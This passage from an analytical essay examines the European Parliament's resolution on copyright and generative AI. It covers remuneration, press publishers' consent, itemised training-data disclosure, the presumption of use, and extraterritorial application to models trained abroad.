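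For past use, Parliament asks the Commission to examine whether "immediate, fair and proportionate" payment is possible. Voss had demanded that the Commission impose a duty to pay. Parliament also opposes any global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment and wants the parties to negotiate the value in good faith. It will be hard to make payment both immediate and individually negotiated, because models have already been trained on billions of items. In its reply, the Commission offered nothing specific on past use.

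ECSA (2026), the European alliance of composers and songwriters, welcomed the resolution and urged the Commission to take its recommendations into account. Keller is more sceptical. In Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), he notes that rights holders are already free to negotiate collective licences. He argues that such licences have not appeared at scale because developers run little legal risk when they train on public content and so have little reason to pay. If he is right, encouragement from the Commission will not change much.

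Keller probably underrates how far this can change. The Munich judgment against OpenAI over song lyrics has raised the risk for developers, and effective opt-outs would let rights holders sell permission to train on their work. His point about who benefits is harder to answer, because a record company can monitor its opt-outs and negotiate, while a freelance illustrator usually cannot. Wolters Kluwer's *Axel Voss' Good Intention* likewise predicts that better opt-outs and more transparency would mainly help larger rights holders, and calls Parliament's focus on licensing premature. It adds that nobody has shown that statutory payment would benefit the creative sector either.

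Keller prefers a levy on the revenue of AI services whose models learned from publicly available information. It would apply when a service earns money, so nobody would have to count copies. The proceeds could also go to public-interest projects that do not sell licences, and part would pay for public AI infrastructure. But the levy raises the question he put to Voss about which revenue counts, for instance when a search engine shows an AI summary beside its advertisements. He concedes that the rate and distribution still need work.

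Geiger, Bossi and Di Lazzaro (2026), in *The Voss and Jensen Parliamentary Reports on Copyright and Generative AI*, find "major incoherencies and contradictions" in the resolution. They doubt that it will achieve either of its aims, European AI development and fair pay for creators. They suggest instead "permitted but paid" mechanisms, under which the law allows the use and requires payment.

That is close to Lucchi's second stage. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia had already proposed a statutory licence for machine learning, which Lucchi criticises. He objects that nobody can accurately value each work's contribution, that developers keep their datasets secret, and that the EU would have to rewrite the 2019 Directive. Much of this applies to his own scheme. He would use statistical estimates to value contributions, but Geiger and Iaia's licence could use those too.

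### Special treatment for the press

Parliament makes its strongest demands for news. It says rights holders, especially press publishers, journalists and news editors, must have "full control" over the use of their content for training, through a working opt-out. Beyond training, it says AI systems may use protected content only with the rights holders' "express consent". This covers retrieval-augmented generation and inference, the stage at which a trained model produces an answer. A developer could therefore train on the archive of a newspaper that had not opted out, but a chatbot could not fetch today's edition to answer a question unless the newspaper had expressly consented.

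Parliament suggests that the Commission explore extending the related rights of press publishers and broadcasters, among others. It also asks for ways to make AI providers compensate news outlets, especially local and regional ones, whose traffic and revenue they demonstrably divert. A small local paper may struggle to prove the lost business on which this compensation would depend. The Commission has promised only to examine how far the existing press publishers' right has helped with licensing, and whether current law can limit the harm when AI answers replace visits to news sites.

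Before the committee vote, COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* called the proposal a new exclusive right that would privilege news over other works and effectively remove news from the TDM exceptions. COMMUNIA repeated the warning after the plenary vote, and Keller makes a similar argument. Both treat the consent requirement as also covering training, but Parliament limits it to purposes "beyond training". The objection is stronger for retrieval, where Parliament would require consent whenever a system uses protected content to answer, while Szpunar would treat only some chatbot answers as infringing.

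The press's privilege is also less exclusive than COMMUNIA suggests. The paragraphs on control and consent refer to rights holders "especially" from the press, so they can include others. Only the proposed extension of related rights is specific to news media and broadcasting. Parliament also contemplates collective licensing for the press, in which the collective body would be presumed to act for every rights holder who does not choose to license individually. This could work much like Lucchi's extended collective licence.

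Recital AC, in which Parliament says that AI models must "incorporate and consider the full spectrum of press publications" so that they do not favour some over others, is difficult to reconcile with full control. A developer cannot include the full spectrum if a newspaper refuses permission. A requirement to include every newspaper would also prevent the developer from rejecting a publisher whose price is too high.

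The recital is almost unchanged from the draft. In a margin note, Keller attributed it to press publishers' attachment to "must carry" rules, which oblige a service to carry certain content. The recital would fit better with the right to refuse if it were read more narrowly, to mean that developers should not discriminate among publishers willing to license. Even then, voluntary licensing could produce the selection that Parliament fears, because a developer may need only a few large newspapers. Voss had warned in the draft's explanatory statement that not every press publisher would get a paid licence, and that those without bargaining power might be left out if they asked for money.

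## Transparency, the presumption of use and models trained abroad

Rights holders can charge for a use of their work, or object to it, only if they know about it. An author who has opted out of text and data mining usually cannot tell from a finished model whether the developer respected the opt-out. The AI Act requires a public summary of the training content, but Voss's explanatory statement to the tabled report calls this "completely inadequate" because it is a summary. A novelist who found a pirate site among the listed domains still would not know whether the developer had copied her novel.

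Lucchi agrees that the summary is almost useless for finding particular infringements, and adds that the Act's protection of trade secrets narrows it further. He goes too far when he writes that the Act relies entirely on providers' goodwill because it lacks audit rights and penalties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But fines can enforce only the existing duty, which a provider can fulfil without naming individual books.

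### Itemised lists, crawler records and watermarks

Voss called for an itemised list of every protected work that a developer used for training in recital O of his draft, and Parliament kept this almost unchanged in recital Y of the resolution. The same duty would apply to retrieval and to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a narrower purpose.

Parliament's proposal would also bind companies that build systems on general-purpose models or merely deploy them, whereas the AI Act's copyright duties apply only to the models' providers. Read literally, recital Y requires a hotel that buys a chatbot for its website to account for the works that a developer in California used to train it, even though the hotel has no way of finding out what they were.

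A developer can list the works it trained on once training ends, but a chatbot that searches the web may fetch new pages for every question. Parliament therefore added a requirement to the draft. Crawlers would have to identify themselves to each website's operator, and AI companies would have to keep detailed records of their crawling. A newspaper could then compare its server logs with a company's records if it had access to them, but Parliament does not say who would have access.

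The strictest wording is in the recitals, where Parliament gives its reasons. The list does not appear in the numbered paragraphs, which contain Parliament's requests. Voss asked for "full, actionable transparency" in paragraph 10 of the draft. Parliament dropped both adjectives from the corresponding paragraph 12 and recommended further work on the template for the existing summary, though it still called for "full transparency" in the next paragraph. The European Commission replied that it would review the template where necessary.

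Parliament is also inconsistent about trade secrets. In recital Y it says that information about the third-party content a company has used is not a trade secret under EU law, yet in paragraph 12 it wants the rules on crawling records to take trade secrets into account. Lucchi thinks providers may lawfully withhold details of a dataset whose value comes from exclusivity, if they have taken reasonable steps to keep it confidential. His view follows the definition in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which a parliamentary resolution cannot change.

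Voss proposes that where secrecy prevents publication, the provider would give the information to the EUIPO, which would act as an intermediary and notify the rights holders concerned. A photographer could then learn about the use of her own pictures without the whole dataset being revealed to competitors. Parliament wants the intermediary to have the powers and resources to check that companies disclose everything. Lucchi points out that the EUIPO currently has no audit power. It would also often struggle to work out whom to notify.

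Watermarks would let rights holders search for their works themselves. A photographer would hide a code in a picture, and AI companies would have to leave the code intact and provide a tool that finds it in their training material. Voss offered this as an alternative to the EUIPO's role, whereas Parliament presents it as a further option and calls watermarking "innovative and robust". That description is optimistic, because a watermark cannot help with pictures that developers collected before it was added, and cropping or compression may damage it. Lucchi mainly discusses watermarking AI output so that people can trace it back to the model.

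### Whether anyone could compile the list

COMMUNIA objects that nobody can make a complete list. Copyright protects many forum posts and holiday snapshots as well as novels, and no register shows who owns them. A single news page may contain the publisher's article, an agency's photograph and a quoted poem. A crawler can record the page's address, but it cannot reliably identify which parts copyright protects or who owns them.

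Developers can still disclose a lot about individual files. LAION's dataset of image links shows that they can list web addresses even for billions of files. The unworkable part of Parliament's proposal is the requirement to identify each *protected* item, because developers would have to decide what copyright covers. A duty to make the addresses searchable would avoid that problem and give many rights holders what they need. For books that a developer obtained as files, the list would need titles instead.

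Lucchi calls full itemised tracking "unrealistic at scale". He is discussing how to share out payments, but disclosure poses much the same practical difficulty. He proposes that developers keep standardised dataset logs, which his proposed unit in the AI Office would check through random audits. Existing databases of music and film rights would then be used to match categories of training data to their probable owners. If a log showed a large collection of recorded music, for instance, the databases could help estimate which catalogues it contained.

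Such an estimate may be good enough to divide a fund, but it does not show whether a particular song was in the dataset, so it would be of little use to a composer in an infringement claim. Lucchi nevertheless treats a log with spot audits as enough for a creator to discover whether her work "sat in the training set". That would be true only if the log listed individual works or an auditor happened to look for hers.

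Rights holders reply that no licensing market can work without detailed disclosure, and Parliament agreed, calling comprehensive transparency an "essential prerequisite". *AI and copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026), a trade-press report on the vote, described the cultural sector as welcoming the text's demands for transparency, authorisation and payment. The argument is convincing for works that developers took from pirate sites or despite an opt-out, because rights holders can hardly bargain with a developer who can deny having taken their work. It is weaker for freely available works without an opt-out because, if Article 4 covers training, a list of those works would only show that the developer had used them lawfully and owed nothing. Lucchi also doubts that transparency alone could create a market, since dealing with so many rights holders individually would probably cost too much for one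 to work.

He justifies stricter disclosure by comparing generative AI to a hamburger made from dozens of unidentified meats, which no food regulator would accept. But labels on processed food list the kinds of ingredient, not every farm they came from, so the comparison supports a better summary more than an itemised list. Labels also need enforcement, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses evidence from nutrition labels to show how disclosure requirements for AI training data could fail at the enforcement stage.

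### The presumption of use

The presumption is meant to make disclosure enforceable. Normally, a rights holder who sues must prove that the defendant copied the work, which is difficult when the evidence is on the defendant's servers. With the presumption, a court would start by assuming that a provider had used the work if the provider had not met its transparency duties.

In paragraph 24, Parliament applies the presumption of use to any generative model or system on the EU market whose provider has not fully complied with the transparency obligations "set out in this resolution". A resolution cannot impose obligations, so the EU would first have to put them into law and decide how much disclosure is enough. Every provider would be in breach if the law required the itemised list from recital Y and COMMUNIA is right that complete lists are impossible. Providers could avoid the presumption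 fairly easily if the law required only the looser documentation from paragraph 12. Recital AB refers to "certain conditions", which leaves room for a threshold, but Parliament does not specify one.

Voss limited the presumption to training, and Parliament extended it to inference and retrieval. In recital Y, Parliament also proposes presuming that AI systems have crawled content whenever they handle users' queries. This broader presumption does not depend on any failure to disclose. Taken literally, it would apply even to a chatbot that answered from its training alone. Parliament does not repeat it in the numbered paragraphs.

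A rights holder who won, with or without the presumption, could recover reasonable and proportionate legal costs from the provider. Parliament extended this to organisations that sue on rights holders' behalf. The rule would change little, because the EU's 2004 Enforcement Directive already makes the losing party pay such costs in most cases. It also would not help a photographer who cannot afford to start a case.

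Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her website with a valid opt-out, and a company releases an image generator without publishing a list of the works used to train it. She sues. The company's crawler records show no visit to her site, and an expert who searches the whole training dataset finds no copy of the picture.

- Under the draft, the presumption is irrebuttable, so the court must disregard this evidence and treat the picture as part of the training data. The opt-out prevents the company from relying on Article 4. Without a licence or another exception, it loses and pays her costs.
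- Under the resolution, the presumption is rebuttable, so the company can present its records and the expert's search. If the court believes them, the photographer must prove the copying in some other way, and she will probably lose.

If the company had kept no usable records, it would probably lose under either version. Parliament's version therefore gives companies a reason to keep good records even if they have failed to publish a list. Voss's version would deter companies more, but the photographer and thousands of others could win claims over works that the company never had. Voss warned in the draft's explanatory statement that lawmakers must weigh presumptions and reversals of the burden of proof very carefully, but he did not explain why this case justified an irrebuttable presumption.

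Without the opt-out, the photographer might lose under both versions. The presumption establishes that the company used the picture, not that the use was unlawful. If Article 4 covers training, as Advocate General Szpunar concluded, and the picture was freely available online, the company has a defence, though poor records might make it hard to show that it took the picture from a lawful source. Parliament blurs the distinction between use and unlawful use in recital AB, which says that presumed use triggers "all applicable legal consequences" of infringement. "Applicable" has to leave room for exceptions, because otherwise a missing list would turn lawful copying into infringement.

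Lucchi goes less far. He writes that lawmakers "might also consider" statutory damages or "presumptive remedies" to help individuals prove their claims, but he does not say what a court would presume. He relies more on audits, which could show what a company actually copied.

### Models trained outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders. Lucchi notes that this holds even within the EU, which has no unitary copyright comparable to the EU trade mark. A developer that copies French novels onto servers in Texas does so under US law and may be able to rely on fair use, a flexible exception that American courts apply case by case. If the developer then offers its model in France, French law does not ordinarily apply to the copying in Texas, but it does cover what happens in France, such as an answer that reproduces a passage from one of the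 novels. Putting a copy of the model on a French server may also infringe if the model has memorised the passage.

Recital 106 of the AI Act deals with part of this gap by extending the Act's duty to have a copyright policy to providers wherever they train their models, so that they cannot gain an advantage by training under lower standards abroad. But it does not give a French novelist a right to sue in France over copies made in Texas.

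In paragraph 16, Parliament wants EU copyright law itself to apply wherever a model was trained, and would bar models from the EU market if their developers had not complied with it. It cites recital 106 in support, although that recital is about a compliance policy. Voss had raised territoriality only in the draft's recitals and explanatory statement, and had not proposed a ban. Parliament writes in recital AH that territoriality "must be adapted", which suggests new legislation, but in paragraph 16 that it "should be construed" in the way Parliament wants, as if judges could already do so.

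The demand is hard to reconcile with international law, which Parliament says it wants to respect. Recital AH refers to the use of "European content". But the Berne Convention requires a member country to give foreign authors the same rights as its own, so a rule for European works alone would be hard to defend. If the rule covered all works, a European court could have to decide whether an American company may copy an American novel in Texas.

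The number of models the ban would affect depends on whether the Article 4 exception covers training. If it does, a developer outside the EU could comply by using lawful sources and respecting opt-outs. If it does not, the EU might have to exclude most of the large models now on sale, because their developers trained them on web pages without licences. Parliament does not say whether infringing the copyright in a single photograph would be enough to bar a model.

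Lucchi proposes making access to the EU market conditional on standardised dataset documentation, subject to random third-party audits. Businesses that deploy a model commercially would have to require its developer, by contract, to disclose summaries of the training data. The EU would then be regulating a product sold in Europe, as it regulates many others, and would not need to extend copyright to copying abroad. But this would not by itself secure payment for European authors whose works a company had copied abroad.

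### Cost and competitiveness

According to Lucchi, the technology sector argues that having to clear rights before training would make AI research unviable. It expects prohibitive administrative costs and fears that large publishers would gain control over the material that new AI companies need. It also compares training to human reading, since people do not pay every author they learn from. These arguments are mainly about licensing, but the point about cost also applies to itemised disclosure. A start-up would have to document as many pages as a big company that trained on the same large web crawl, with far fewer staff.

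Szczepanski reported that Parliament sided with the cultural sector against the technology companies. Voss, however, accepts part of the companies' case in his explanatory statement, where he describes European AI as "severely lagging behind" and in need of support without additional obstacles. But he also argues that trustworthy AI needs high-quality data from creators, who can keep producing it only if they earn money from it. Parliament makes a similar argument in recital B. That argument supports paying creators, but it does not address the cost of compiling lists.

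The territorial demand addresses competitiveness more directly. If EU rules covered only training in Europe, European developers would bear costs that their American rivals could avoid, and companies would have a reason to train elsewhere. Applying the same rules to every model on the EU market would remove that disadvantage within the EU. But European developers would still have the extra costs when they competed abroad, and European businesses could lose access to foreign models they rely on.

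Lucchi gives more weight to the burden on small developers than Parliament does. He would let non-profit groups that adapt open-source models file a short summary if they stayed below a threshold such as 250 hours of graphics-processor time or €750,000 in turnover. The full duties would apply once a company built the model into a commercial service. He also argues that lax rules favour companies that already have a lot of data, though strict rules may favour the same companies because they can afford the lawyers and licences. Parliament proposes no exemption from disclosure for small developers, so under paragraph 24 a start-up with an incomplete list would face the same presumption as Google.
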